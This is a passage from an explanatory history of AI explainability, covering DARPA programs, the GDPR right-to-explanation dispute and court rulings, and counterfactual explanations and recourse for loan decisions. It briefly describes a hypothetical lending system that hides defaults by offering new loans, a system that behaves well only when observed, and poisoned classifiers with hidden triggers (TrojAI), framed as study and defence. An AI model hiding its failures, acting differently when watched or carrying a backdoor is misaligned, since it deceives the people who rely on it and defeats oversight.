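Even so, these methods were poorly suited to finding an objective that nobody intended. Network Dissection can only match units to concepts on a list that people prepared in advance. Bau and colleagues point out that a unit will score badly if it detects an understandable concept missing from their list. The list included lamps, wheels and shades of color, and was unlikely to include an unintended goal. The networks they studied classified or generated pictures, so there was little reason to look for one. The group wanted to know what a network had learned,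 both out of scientific curiosity and to improve the network. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) contrasts the approach with heat maps, which show which parts of an image influence a network's decision.

### Assurance and robustness in other programs

DARPA addressed unsafe and vulnerable AI mostly outside the XAI program. In 2017 it announced Assured Autonomy, a program for vehicles and other machines that keep learning. Before a machine enters service, engineers can normally argue that it meets its safety requirements, but that argument may no longer hold once the machine has learned something new. Assured Autonomy therefore funded ways to verify such systems mathematically, monitor them in operation and keep the safety argument up to date.

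In 2019 DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a program on deliberate attacks against AI systems. A few stickers on a stop sign can make an image classifier misread it, and someone who can tamper with training data can cause errors in the model trained on it. GARD's researchers developed defenses against such attacks and a common way to test them.

Assured Autonomy and GARD came later, so they cannot explain why the 2016 announcement focused on users, but they show how DARPA divided the work once it had several programs. XAI's researchers could assume that a system might make mistakes and concentrate on helping people notice them. Assured Autonomy checked systems against engineers' written requirements, which is safety in the engineering sense. GARD dealt with human adversaries outside the system. None of the three programs had the task of finding out whether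 a system had learned a goal of its own.

The XAI program came nearest to this in a joint project with TrojAI, a program of the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA. TrojAI deals with poisoned classifiers, which behave normally until a hidden trigger in the image, such as a patch of color, makes them give a wrong answer. The project therefore treated the model itself as suspect, but only because someone might have sabotaged it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon built a tool that lets a person generate altered images, look for patterns that might be triggers, and test them on the classifier. Turek reports that a person with this tool did better than the automated detectors of September 2020. The project also showed that an attacker doesn't need the exact trigger, so people other than the one who poisoned a classifier could exploit it.

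## The dispute over a right to explanation in European law, 2016 to 2026

DARPA could choose whom its explanations should serve, but companies in Europe had to comply with a law. In April 2016, four months before DARPA's announcement, the European Parliament adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data. It took effect in May 2018 and also applies to companies outside the EU that process data about people inside it. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

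The GDPR did not clearly say whether people affected by an algorithm's decision had a right to have it explained. Many people believed they did, but lawyers argued about it for years. The EU's highest court settled the main question only in 2025, long after computer scientists had begun citing the supposed right as a reason to work on explanations.

### Three passages in the GDPR

Article 22 covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. People have a right not to be subject to these decisions unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorizes them or the person has explicitly consented. Where an organization relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision,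 but the article does not mention explanations.

Articles 13 and 14 require an organization to tell people about such automated decisions around the time it obtains their data. The organization must also give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decisions' significance and expected consequences for them. Article 15 entitles a person to request the same information later.

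Recital 71, in the GDPR's preamble, repeats the safeguards of Article 22 and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". No other passage in the GDPR mentions such a right. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but recitals are not binding, so they cannot create a rule by themselves.

### Goodman and Flaxman announce a right

In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) wrote that the law would "effectively create a 'right to explanation'". They first presented the paper at a workshop on interpretable machine learning, where they based the right on Recital 71. In a later version they dropped that argument and relied on Articles 13 and 14.

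Goodman and Flaxman's very short legal argument goes straight from the duty to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" to the question of what it takes to explain an algorithm's decision. Their whole claim depends on this step, but they do not defend it, even though a lender could describe how it scores applicants in general without explaining why it refused a particular one.

They were more specific about what an explanation should contain. They said it should at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, so that people can ask which inputs matter most, or whether the model is less likely to recommend loans for minority applicants. They thought neural networks might be the hardest models to explain, and pointed to methods that measure each input's influence using only black-box access. A researcher could therefore meet their standard without examining a model's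 internals.

Goodman and Flaxman presented the GDPR to computer scientists as an opportunity, and many took it up. Lipton's paper on interpretability, from the same workshop, cited the new right. In 2017 the legal scholars Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, described "immense interest from the technical community". The law did not cause all of this interest. The first paper they list, Caruana's work on pneumonia risk, appeared in 2015, and researchers can mention a law in an introduction without being motivated by it. But the GDPR gave the field a deadline and identified the person who needed the explanation as someone subject to a decision.

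### The case against the right

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017) that people were confusing different kinds of explanation. One kind, which they call system functionality, describes how a system works in general, and another gives the reasons for a specific decision. An explanation can also come before a decision (ex ante) or after it (ex post).

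Before our loan applicant applies, the lender can tell her that it scores income, missed payments and years at an address, and that it refuses people with low scores. It must score her application before it can tell her that she scored 0.7 and that her missed payments lowered her score by 1.6 points. Wachter and colleagues took the popular "right to explanation" to mean this second kind of statement, and looked in three places for a legal basis for it.

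The first was Article 22, where their case was strongest. Only the non-binding recital mentions an explanation, and the omission from the article looked deliberate. In 2013 a European Parliament committee had proposed a binding right to "human assessment and an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted the explanation in a recital, and the final text put it there. In the Parliament's version, "such assessment" plainly meant human assessment, so the explanation might have covered the reviewer's decision more than the algorithm's. When Goodman and Flaxman quoted the recital in their first version, they inserted "algorithmic" before "assessment".

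Wachter and colleagues concluded that Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR do not give people a right to an explanation of a specific decision. An organization has to provide the information these articles require when it collects the data, so it cannot give reasons for a decision it has not yet made.

Article 15 was harder for them because a person can invoke it after a refusal. They argued that it uses the same wording as Articles 13 and 14 and should mean the same thing, and that "envisaged consequences" refers to the future. They added that most countries had limited a similar right in the EU's 1995 data protection law to general information about a system. They admitted that the wording alone could not settle the matter, so their denial of the right relied largely on courts reading the new law like the old one.

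In their view, people had only a limited "right to be informed" about how a system works. Even this right might apply to few decisions, because an organization could perhaps avoid Article 22 by giving an employee a trivial part in the process.

### The replies

Selbst and Powles agreed that Article 22 does not create a right to explanation on its own, but found one in Articles 13 to 15. They argued that information about how a system works is also an explanation, so Wachter and colleagues had denied the right in their title but accepted a version of it under another name. They feared that the first company to face a lawsuit would cite that title in its defense.

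They also argued against the distinction between systems and decisions. A trained model normally gives the same output for the same input, so anyone who fully understands a system can work out what it will decide in a particular case, even in advance. If the lender published its formula, our applicant could calculate her 0.7 before applying.

This is correct but proves less than it seems to, because neither side thought the GDPR requires a complete account of a system, and a partial account can leave a decision unexplained. If a lender says that missed payments matter most on average, an applicant it refused because of her low income learns very little. Selbst and Powles answered that such information would not be meaningful *to her*. Their argument therefore depends on defining "meaningful" information as information good enough for a person to use her rights, for example to contest a decision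 or to recognize that she may have a discrimination claim.

They also had a good reply on Article 15. Wachter and colleagues had used the timing of the notices to interpret Articles 13 and 14, then applied that interpretation to Article 15, where the timing problem does not arise.

Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé reached a similar conclusion in *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists* (2017). They read Articles 13 to 15 together with Article 22, and argued that people should be able to understand how an algorithm is built and how an organization uses it. The combined reading matters because it makes the information serve the right to contest a decision. They also thought that Article 22 should still apply when a human's role in the decision is purely nominal.

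Europe's data protection authorities agreed with Selbst and Powles about nominal human involvement. Their draft guidelines of October 2017 required oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. But the authorities were closer to Wachter and colleagues on the main question. The draft described Article 15 as a general form of oversight, not as a right to an explanation of a particular decision, as Selbst and Powles acknowledged in a footnote.

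### Whether an explanation is the right remedy

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that a right to explanation would help people much. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), they argued that people harmed by an automated decision usually want it changed or never made, and an explanation does neither. The right also covered few of the cases that had alarmed the public. And it relied on individuals to notice an automated decision, request an explanation, understand it and then challenge the organization.

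Their argument depends mostly on this last point, because it would hold even if every company gave perfect explanations. They preferred measures that do not depend on someone complaining, such as the GDPR's requirement that organizations assess risky data processing in advance, and its provisions for certification. They did see some use for explanations limited to how a model treats cases close to one person's, which researchers could produce without examining the model's internal workings.

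Edwards and Veale returned to the legal question in *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), whose subtitle proposes a "right to better decisions". They called the GDPR's provisions a "strange mishmash of texts" that countries might interpret differently. A 2016 French law had already gone further for decisions by public bodies. It lets a citizen ask which data an algorithm used and how it weighted them, even if an official made the final decision.

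Wachter and Mittelstadt also tried to get around the dispute. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, they and Chris Russell proposed telling people how their data would have had to differ for the decision to change. This was another approach that did not require examining the model's internals.

### What the Court of Justice decided

The Court of Justice of the European Union first had to decide who makes an automated decision. In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), a German credit bureau argued that it only supplied scores, and that lenders made the decisions. This would have left a gap, because the lender might not know how the bureau had calculated the score and the bureau would not have to explain a decision it had not made. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when it grants or refuses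 a contract. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that the judgment did not determine how much information people can demand. (In the United States, by contrast, the lender has to give its own reasons for a refusal.)

The Court dealt with that question on February 27, 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, called CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. However, the score the agency sent her indicated very good credit. The agency also told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting".

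An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had already complied. CK went to court again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who wanted CK to receive the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule over about a year, so that CK could check this information.

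The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of its result. The agency must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", in a concise and intelligible form. Merely handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not satisfy this duty, because most people could not use them. A company is not excused because its system is complicated. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Our lender, for instance, could tell its applicant that she would have received the loan without her two missed payments.

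The ruling mostly supported Selbst and Powles. The Court found the right in Article 15 and interpreted it by its purpose, which is to let people express their views and contest a decision under Article 22. It also required an explanation of the result, so a general description of the system is no longer enough. But the Court did not contradict Wachter and colleagues on the status of recitals, because it used Recital 71 to interpret a binding article, which is what recitals are for. Wachter and colleagues had also allowed that future judgments might establish a right to explanation.

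The expert's list would have helped someone check whether the agency was telling the truth. The Court's standard puts the reader's understanding first, although the words "actually applied" mean that an explanation must also be somewhat faithful to what the agency did. CK's case shows why both matter, since she had received a favorable score that did not fit the refusal. The Court said that the agency must explain the discrepancy if the Vienna court confirms it, but it did not give her the list of other people's scores.

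Companies had often cited trade secrets to avoid giving details, and Austrian law generally denied access that would reveal one. The Court rejected this general exclusion. A company that claims a trade secret must now submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

The case also supports Edwards and Veale. The dispute was over a phone contract worth €120 a year, and more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favor and the judgment that defined what she could demand.

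### What one person's explanation leaves out

Like an American adverse action notice, an explanation under the GDPR reveals little about how a system treats other people. Goodman and Flaxman's paper includes an example in which a personal right to explanation would work badly. They simulated groups of 500 people who each had a 95% chance of repaying a loan, whatever their race. A cautious lender approved an applicant only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the prediction was above 90%. When non-white people made up less than 30% of the population, there was too little data on them to make the predictions certain enough, and the lender refused them all. It could truthfully tell each of them that its prediction was too uncertain. Someone would have to compare the groups and examine the training data to discover the pattern and its cause.

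European regulators considered checks of this kind. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) contrasts the information that Article 15 gives individuals with the "algorithmic auditing" in the authorities' guidelines, a task for experts. These audits test whether algorithms perform as intended without producing discriminatory, erroneous or unjustified results. Such an audit is much closer to the inspector's question about the loan formula, but a refused applicant cannot demand one under Article 15.

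The right also applies only to people whose data the system has processed and whom the decision significantly affects. If an AI system writes software or manages a warehouse, there may be nobody who can ask for an explanation. People who like a decision have little reason to ask. For example, the learning system described earlier hides defaults by offering new loans. A borrower who asked why she got one might hear that she was about to miss a payment. This would be true and would sound like good service, but she wouldn't learn from it that the system was hiding defaults.

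### The AI Act and the proposed changes to the GDPR

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 includes an explicit right to explanation in a binding article, Article 86. A person can ask an organization for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right covers most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

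Article 86 can apply even where an employee makes the final choice, because the decision need not be fully automated. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. After the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, Article 86 will probably add little for people whom a lender refuses automatically, and more for people whose cases a human decides with an AI system's help.

It is less certain when people can use this right. Article 86 was originally to apply from August 2, 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Council adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the AI Act, on June 29, 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the regulation postpones the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and for some systems to August 2, 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it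 depends on the category of high-risk systems, so the delay may well affect it in practice.

The GDPR's text on automated decisions has not changed so far. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organizations may make fully automated decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. In February the member states began discussing a compromise text from the Council's presidency (2026), and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that it appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. By June the AI and GDPR proposals had "diverged sharply", according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), with a provisional agreement only on AI. Article 15 refers to Article 22 to define which decisions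 it covers, so a later amendment to Article 22 could still affect the right the Court recognized.

Separate provisions of the AI Act address a risk much closer to a misaligned objective. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce systemic risks. Recital 110 lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that need attention. The European Commission supervises these developers, who must meet this duty whether or not anyone asks why a model made a particular decision about them.

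## Counterfactual explanations and recourse, 2017 to 2026

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations, which tell people how their data would have had to differ for a decision to change. Companies could offer these explanations regardless of what European law required. In one example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells them it would have granted the loan if they had earned £45,000. The paper's title describes these as explanations "without opening the black box".

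They started from three things people might want to do about a decision: understand it, contest it, or change their situation to get a better one next time. In their view, none of these requires an explanation of the model's internal logic. They doubted that such an explanation could ever mean much to a layperson, because a network may have more than ten million parameters and people can hold only about seven items in working memory. They also expected counterfactuals to build trust, protect trade secrets and spare companies the difficult work of interpreting their models.

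### Searching for the nearest approval

Training a model means holding the examples fixed and adjusting the weights until the outputs fit. The search for a counterfactual holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input instead. If x is the person's data, x′ an altered version, f(x′) the model's output for it and y′ the output the person wants, the computer looks for the x′ that minimizes

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

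The squared part is zero when the altered data produce the wanted output. The distance d grows as the data move away from the person's own, and λ sets how much missing the target counts compared with distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring distance as

d(x, x′) = sum over all inputs of |x − x′| / MAD

MAD is the input's median absolute deviation, which measures how much the input typically varies between people. For incomes of 20,000, 30,000, 50,000, 70,000 and 110,000, the median is 50,000. The incomes differ from it by 30,000, 20,000, 0, 20,000 and 60,000, and the median of these differences, the MAD, is 20,000. One very rich person hardly affects the MAD, and dividing by it puts income and missed payments on a common scale. Adding up absolute differences also tends to produce answers that are easier to read because they change only one or two inputs.

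Our loan applicant scored 0.7 and needs 2.0. Suppose that among the lender's past applicants the MAD is 20,000 for income, one for missed payments and three for years at an address. Income then gives her the largest gain in score for a given distance, so the search changes only her income. The result depends on λ:

| λ | Income in the result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40,000 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 56,000 | 1.50 |
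| 10 | 65,000 | 1.95 |
| 100 | 65,900 | 1.995 |

At λ = 0.3, any change to her income would add more to the distance term than it takes off the squared term, so her income stays the same. A larger λ brings the score closer to the target, but the distance term always keeps it slightly below. The search therefore raises λ in steps until the score is close enough, and the lender can then tell her that she would have received the loan with an income of 66,000.

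With a formula this simple, the lender could work out the answer by hand. For a neural network, the computer calculates how the total would respond to a tiny change in each input, adjusts the inputs to lower the total, and repeats. The software that trains networks can do this without modification. The search can get stuck at a point that is better only than those nearby, so Wachter and colleagues run it several times from random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative advice.

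The model stays a black box only to the applicant. The lender's computer has to calculate with the model's weights, although nobody has to interpret them. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) lists later methods that use genetic algorithms and work with any type of model.

### How the choice of distance picks the advice

The applicant could make up her missing 1.3 points in several ways. An extra 26,000 of income is enough. Two fewer missed payments would add 1.6, and an extra 10,000 of income together with one fewer missed payment would add exactly 1.3. The nearest of these depends on how much income and missed payments vary among the people in the lender's records. Here are the distances for three lenders that use the same formula but have different past applicants:

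| MAD of income | MAD of missed payments | 26,000 more income | Two fewer missed payments | 10,000 more income and one fewer missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | **1.30** | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 1.04 | 1.00 | **0.90** |
| 10,000 | 2 | 2.60 | **1.00** | 1.50 |

Each lender would give her different advice, and each could truthfully call it the smallest change that gets her the loan.

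Wachter and colleagues demonstrate this with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They searched for changes to these inputs that would give each student an average predicted grade. One student had a grade-point average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With an ordinary squared distance, which ignores how much each input varies, the search changed these to 8.4 and 20.6, although grade-point averages normally go up to only about 4. With the MAD, it kept the grade-point average at 2.7 and raised the exam score to 34.9.

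The search also produced impossible values for race, which the data record as 0 for white and 1 for black. Wachter and colleagues solved this by running the search once with each value and keeping the closer result. Our lender would have to do the same for missed payments, because the search could otherwise return a fraction, such as 1.625 fewer missed payments. With this fix, the nearest counterfactuals for the two black students in their examples included being white, which shows that the network's predictions depended on race. None of the white students' counterfactuals mentioned race. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that an explanation that doesn't mention race is not evidence that race was irrelevant, and they say that large-scale statistics are probably a better way to find bias.

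For images, the nearest counterfactual may not explain anything. Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers already used nearly the same search to find the smallest change that makes a network mislabel a picture, and people can often barely see that change. A list of slightly altered pixels is much less useful than telling an applicant that she needs to earn 66,000. Wachter and colleagues thought counterfactuals needed further research before anyone could rely on them for data such as images.

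Even with loans, an applicant cannot follow advice about missed payments, because she cannot go back and pay on time. Like an adverse action notice, the advice can still point her to a mistake in her record, but it is no use to her if the record is correct. Two of her three counterfactuals therefore help her contest the decision but not change the next one.

### Restricting the search to what people can change

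Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, concentrated on changing the next decision. They define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs that are open to them. Their method applies to linear models, which add up weighted inputs as our lender's formula does. It looks for the cheapest action among those the person could take:

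minimize cost(a), where f(x + a) is an approval and a is a permitted action

The user of the method first lists the permitted changes to each input. For example, age and the number of past missed payments cannot fall, and a person can cancel a whole credit card but not half of one. The computer then solves an integer program, an optimization problem whose variables take only whole-number values. Each permitted change has a variable that is 1 if the plan includes it and 0 if not. The plan may include at most one change per input, and the gains must total at least the missing points.

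Suppose our applicant can raise her income by 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 and stay at her address for up to five more years. Earning 30,000 more would add 1.5 points, while earning 20,000 more and staying three more years would add exactly 1.3. Ustun and colleagues compare such plans by how far each change would move the person in the ranking of the population, and take the largest move as the plan's difficulty. If 30,000 would carry her past 35% of the population, 20,000 past 25% and three more years past 20%, the first plan has a difficulty of 0.35 and the second 0.25, so the lender should recommend the second.

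If she can raise her income by only 10,000, her best possible gain is 1.0, and she has no recourse. The integer program can prove this, but a search like that of Wachter and colleagues can't, because it might miss an answer that exists. The proof requires a linear model with known weights. Ustun and colleagues write that one could approximate a more complex model with a linear one near the person's data, but that this could only find actions, not prove that none exist.

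Ustun and colleagues tested the method on three sets of credit records. On one, which covered the credit card payments of 30,000 people, they trained several models that differed in how strongly the training limited the weights. This setting had little effect on accuracy but a large effect on recourse, because the more restricted models used fewer inputs that people could change. The median effort recourse required, as the researchers measured it, rose from 0.20 to 0.39, and some people lost recourse altogether. The cause was an input that recorded whether someone had ever defaulted on a loan. The researchers suggest recording only recent defaults instead, so that people could qualify again by waiting and paying on time.

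On another dataset, they removed everyone under 35 from the training data to imitate the real shortage of credit records for young adults. The median cost of recourse for young adults was 0.66 under this model, compared with 0.14 under a model trained on everyone. In a third experiment, the cost of recourse differed between men and women although the model did not use gender. A lender that looked only at accuracy, or only at one applicant's explanation, would have missed these differences. So an auditor can also measure recourse across a population, which comes closer to the inspector's question about the loan formula.

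The quality of the advice depends heavily on which changes are permitted. In the experiment with young adults, Ustun and colleagues treated everything except age and the number of dependents as changeable. Their suggestions for one 28-year-old include reducing the number of payments 30 to 59 days late from one to zero, which would require changing the past. Another suggestion is to increase the number of payments 60 to 89 days late from zero to one. A person would be foolish to follow this, but it might show a developer that the model has learned a strange pattern.

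Restricting the search to actionable changes can also remove useful evidence. The unrestricted search on the law school data revealed that the network depended on race, because some of the counterfactuals it returned changed a person's race. A search for recourse would have excluded those counterfactuals.

### When one change moves another

Even when every suggested change is possible, people may follow the advice and still be refused. Suppose our applicant reaches the 66,000 the lender advised by taking a job in another city. She has to move, so her years at her address fall from three to zero. Her new score is 3.3 − 1.6 + 0 = 1.7, and she now needs an income of 72,000 to pass. If she instead stays where she is and waits three years for a raise, the extra years add 0.3 to her score, and 60,000 is enough. The counterfactual was correct about the formula, but it assumed that nothing except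 her income would change.

Karimi and colleagues therefore replace changes to inputs with interventions, which are actions in a causal model of the world. In their main example, a person earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000, so this person is $25,000 short. The nearest counterfactual is a balance of $30,000. But suppose people save 30% of their salary, so that a raise also increases the balance. The effect of a $10,000 raise then takes three steps to calculate:

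1. Work out what the causal model leaves unexplained about this person. Thirty percent of $75,000 is $22,500, so $2,500 of the balance comes from something else.
2. Set the salary to $85,000.
3. Recalculate whatever depends on the salary. The new balance is 0.3 × $85,000 + $2,500 = $28,000.

The total is now $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, and the lender approves the loan. By Karimi and colleagues' measure, this takes about half as much effort as saving another $5,000. They also prove that directly following a counterfactual is guaranteed to work in general only if the inputs the person changes do not affect any others.

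They tried the method on German credit records. For a 32-year-old man whom the model considered risky, the older approach recommended waiting until he was 38. The causal approach recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. Across 50 people with unfavorable predictions, the older approach's recommendations required on average 39% more effort for one type of model and 65% more for another. These figures depend on how effort was measured and on a causal model with only four inputs, whose equations the researchers estimated from the same kind of data.

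The need for causal knowledge is the main weakness of the approach, because a lender rarely knows what causes what in its applicants' lives. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) proposes a probabilistic way to handle this uncertainty. Wachter and colleagues had considered causal models in 2017 but decided against them because accurate ones are hard to build and even harder to explain to laypeople. They also pointed out that a person checking her file for mistakes doesn't need a causal model, since a wrong entry for income does not alter the entry for her address. Causal knowledge therefore matters much more for acting on a decision than for contesting it.

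### What the lender has to assume

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, criticize both counterfactuals and the reason codes in American credit notices for drawing attention to a few inputs and leaving out the rest. One assumption they identify is that a change in an input corresponds to an action someone can take, which is the problem Karimi and colleagues address. Another is that data can show how hard a change is to make. One lender's records might equate a year in a job with $5,000 of income and a competitor's with $10,000, but neither figure shows whether the extra year or the extra income is harder for a particular applicant to gain.

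An explanation also doesn't account for the rest of the person's life. Someone who wants a new job for its health insurance should probably not stay in the old one because a lender advised longer employment. And more of the advised change may not always help. A model might favor people who have spent two to four years in a job over those who have spent five, so an applicant who overshoots the target could end up worse off.

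Researchers have replied by offering people several counterfactuals to choose from, or by asking them which changes they would find easiest. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) revisits how to fit permitted actions to the individual. Barocas and colleagues think such remedies have drawbacks. To give advice that suits an applicant, a lender would need to know about her health, her family and her plans, which she may not want to share. More explanations also reveal more of the model. If our lender tells the applicant that she needs either 26,000 more income, or 10,000 more and one fewer missed payment, she can work out that it treats a missed payment as equivalent to 16,000 of income, and with a few more answers she could work out the whole formula.

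Their most serious objection is that the lender has the power to choose, from many true explanations, the one that suits its own interests. For example, it might tell an applicant how to qualify for an expensive loan without mentioning that a different change would get her a cheaper one. She has no way to notice this, because the explanation is correct. A rule that fixed the distance measure and the list of permitted actions in advance would limit the lender's discretion, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as easy for everyone.

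### Advice that expires

Lenders retrain their models as the economy and their customers change. If our applicant spends a year raising her income to 66,000 and the lender meanwhile raises its cutoff to 2.2, it will refuse her again. Wachter and colleagues suggested that a company could agree by contract to honor its advice for a set period. This would protect the applicant fully, but the lender would have to make some loans that are too risky under its new model. It would probably respond by giving more cautious advice or charging for the risk.

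The advice itself can also cause the change. Suppose 1,000 borrowers have just passed the cutoff and 5% of them default. The lender then advises refused applicants to earn more, and 500 of them take second jobs, get the loan and then quit those jobs. If 15% of these 500 default, the default rate among all 1,500 borrowers rises to about 8%. A model trained on the new data will probably give less weight to income, and the advice may no longer work for the next person who follows it.

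*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) turns this into a formal requirement. Advice is performatively valid if the best model for the new data would also accept everyone the original model would accept after they followed the advice, no matter how much of the new data comes from people who followed it. Advice meets this requirement whenever the original model remains the best one for the data it helps to create, though this condition is not necessary.

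*Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) looks for advice that lasts, and *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025) studies predictions that people cannot change. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), which is also about keeping advice valid when a model changes, notes that the nearest-point definition of 2017 remains popular in research on fairness and on the long-term effects of recourse. Much of the field's attention has therefore gone to making the original kind of advice more reliable, and the explanation is still a change to the inputs.

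### Gaming and real improvement

The second jobs in this example are gaming, since they change the score without making the borrowers better able to repay. Ustun and colleagues point out that this can also hurt the borrowers by leaving them with loans they cannot afford. They propose that lenders recommend only actions likely to improve both the prediction and the actual outcome. Paying off a debt might qualify, but briefly taking a second job would not. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) also connects advice worth following with advice that still works after the model changes.

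To apply this filter, a lender has to know which actions cause people to repay, and a model trained only to predict repayment does not show that. A model built from inputs that nobody can change would be hard to game, but it would leave people without recourse. Ustun and colleagues add that, despite the risk of gaming, American law requires reasons for refusals and credit bureaus offer simulators that show people how to raise their scores.

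### Success without knowledge of model internals

Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual, which is a clear advantage over many other post-hoc explanations. If the lender enters an income of 66,000 and the score is 2.0, the counterfactual is true. In this narrow sense, counterfactuals are faithful by construction and much better than a plausible story about the applicant's current job.

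A counterfactual explanation describes only a model's inputs and outputs. The objective used to find it depends on the model's weights only through f(x′), so two models with identical outputs have identical counterfactuals, however differently they work inside. The later standards for recourse cover whether the advice works, how much effort it takes, whether the person can follow it and how long it remains valid. Researchers can assess all of these without knowing what a network's internal representations stand for. Ustun and colleagues state that recourse is not designed to reveal how a model operates. Wachter and colleagues accept that counterfactuals may be insufficient where people need to understand a system's functionality, and they wanted research on other forms of interpretability to continue.

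A counterfactual search could in principle help expose a system that behaves well only when someone is checking. An investigator would have to know or guess which input the system uses to detect observation, and the search would have to vary that input. A search for recourse would leave it out, since a loan applicant cannot control whether the lender's auditors are watching.

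## Explicability in AI ethics guidelines, 2018 to 2020

Research on recourse dealt with models that make decisions about people, but the ethics guidelines that companies, governments and expert groups published in the same years were meant for all AI. Most of these groups wanted people to be able to understand AI. Some European groups called this explicability, a principle that combines intelligibility (how a system works) with accountability (who is responsible for it). In later checklists and intergovernmental standards, the principle mostly required organizations to disclose information and keep records.

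### Four principles from medicine and a fifth

The term "explicability" became prominent through *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018), a paper from a European project of the same name with a committee of 12 experts. The committee's chairman, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, had co-written the 2017 article that argued the GDPR contained no right to explanation. The committee compared 47 principles from six existing sets, including the Asilomar principles of 2017, the Montreal Declaration and a list from a House of Lords committee.

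Most of these fitted under four headings that medical ethicists already used: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy (let people decide for themselves) and justice (share benefits and burdens fairly). In medicine it is usually clear who is the doctor and who is the patient, but with AI, a small group designs systems that affect nearly everyone else, and often only experts can tell how those systems work, if anyone can. Floridi and colleagues report that all six documents addressed this with calls for AI's decisions to be understandable and for someone to answer for them, although their paper quotes only five. They combined the various terms into "explicability", which covers both how AI works and who is responsible for the way it works.

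"AI4People" (2018) argued that its other four principles, beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice, depend on explicability. People have to understand a system's actual effects on society to know whether it does good or harm. They need to know how AI would act in their place to decide whether to delegate a decision to it. And if the outcome is bad, justice requires holding the people and organizations behind the system accountable, which takes some understanding of why it happened.

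These arguments call for different kinds of knowledge. The justice argument requires an explanation after the event and someone to hold responsible. The autonomy argument requires much more, because a lender deciding whether to hand its loan business to a learning system has to know how the system will treat new borrowers. This is close to the inspector's question about the loan formula, and the lender cannot answer it from a file of past decisions.

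Floridi and colleagues' practical recommendations mostly followed the argument about justice. They called for a framework covering "AI systems that make socially significant decisions", under which individuals could obtain a "factual, direct, and clear explanation". They also wanted courts to be able to scrutinize algorithms, auditors to look for unwanted consequences such as unfair bias, and perhaps an AI ombudsperson to handle complaints. So they had already narrowed the principle in the paper that proposed it. They mentioned machines that behave unpredictably or improve themselves, but under non-maleficence.

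### What the EU's expert group asked for

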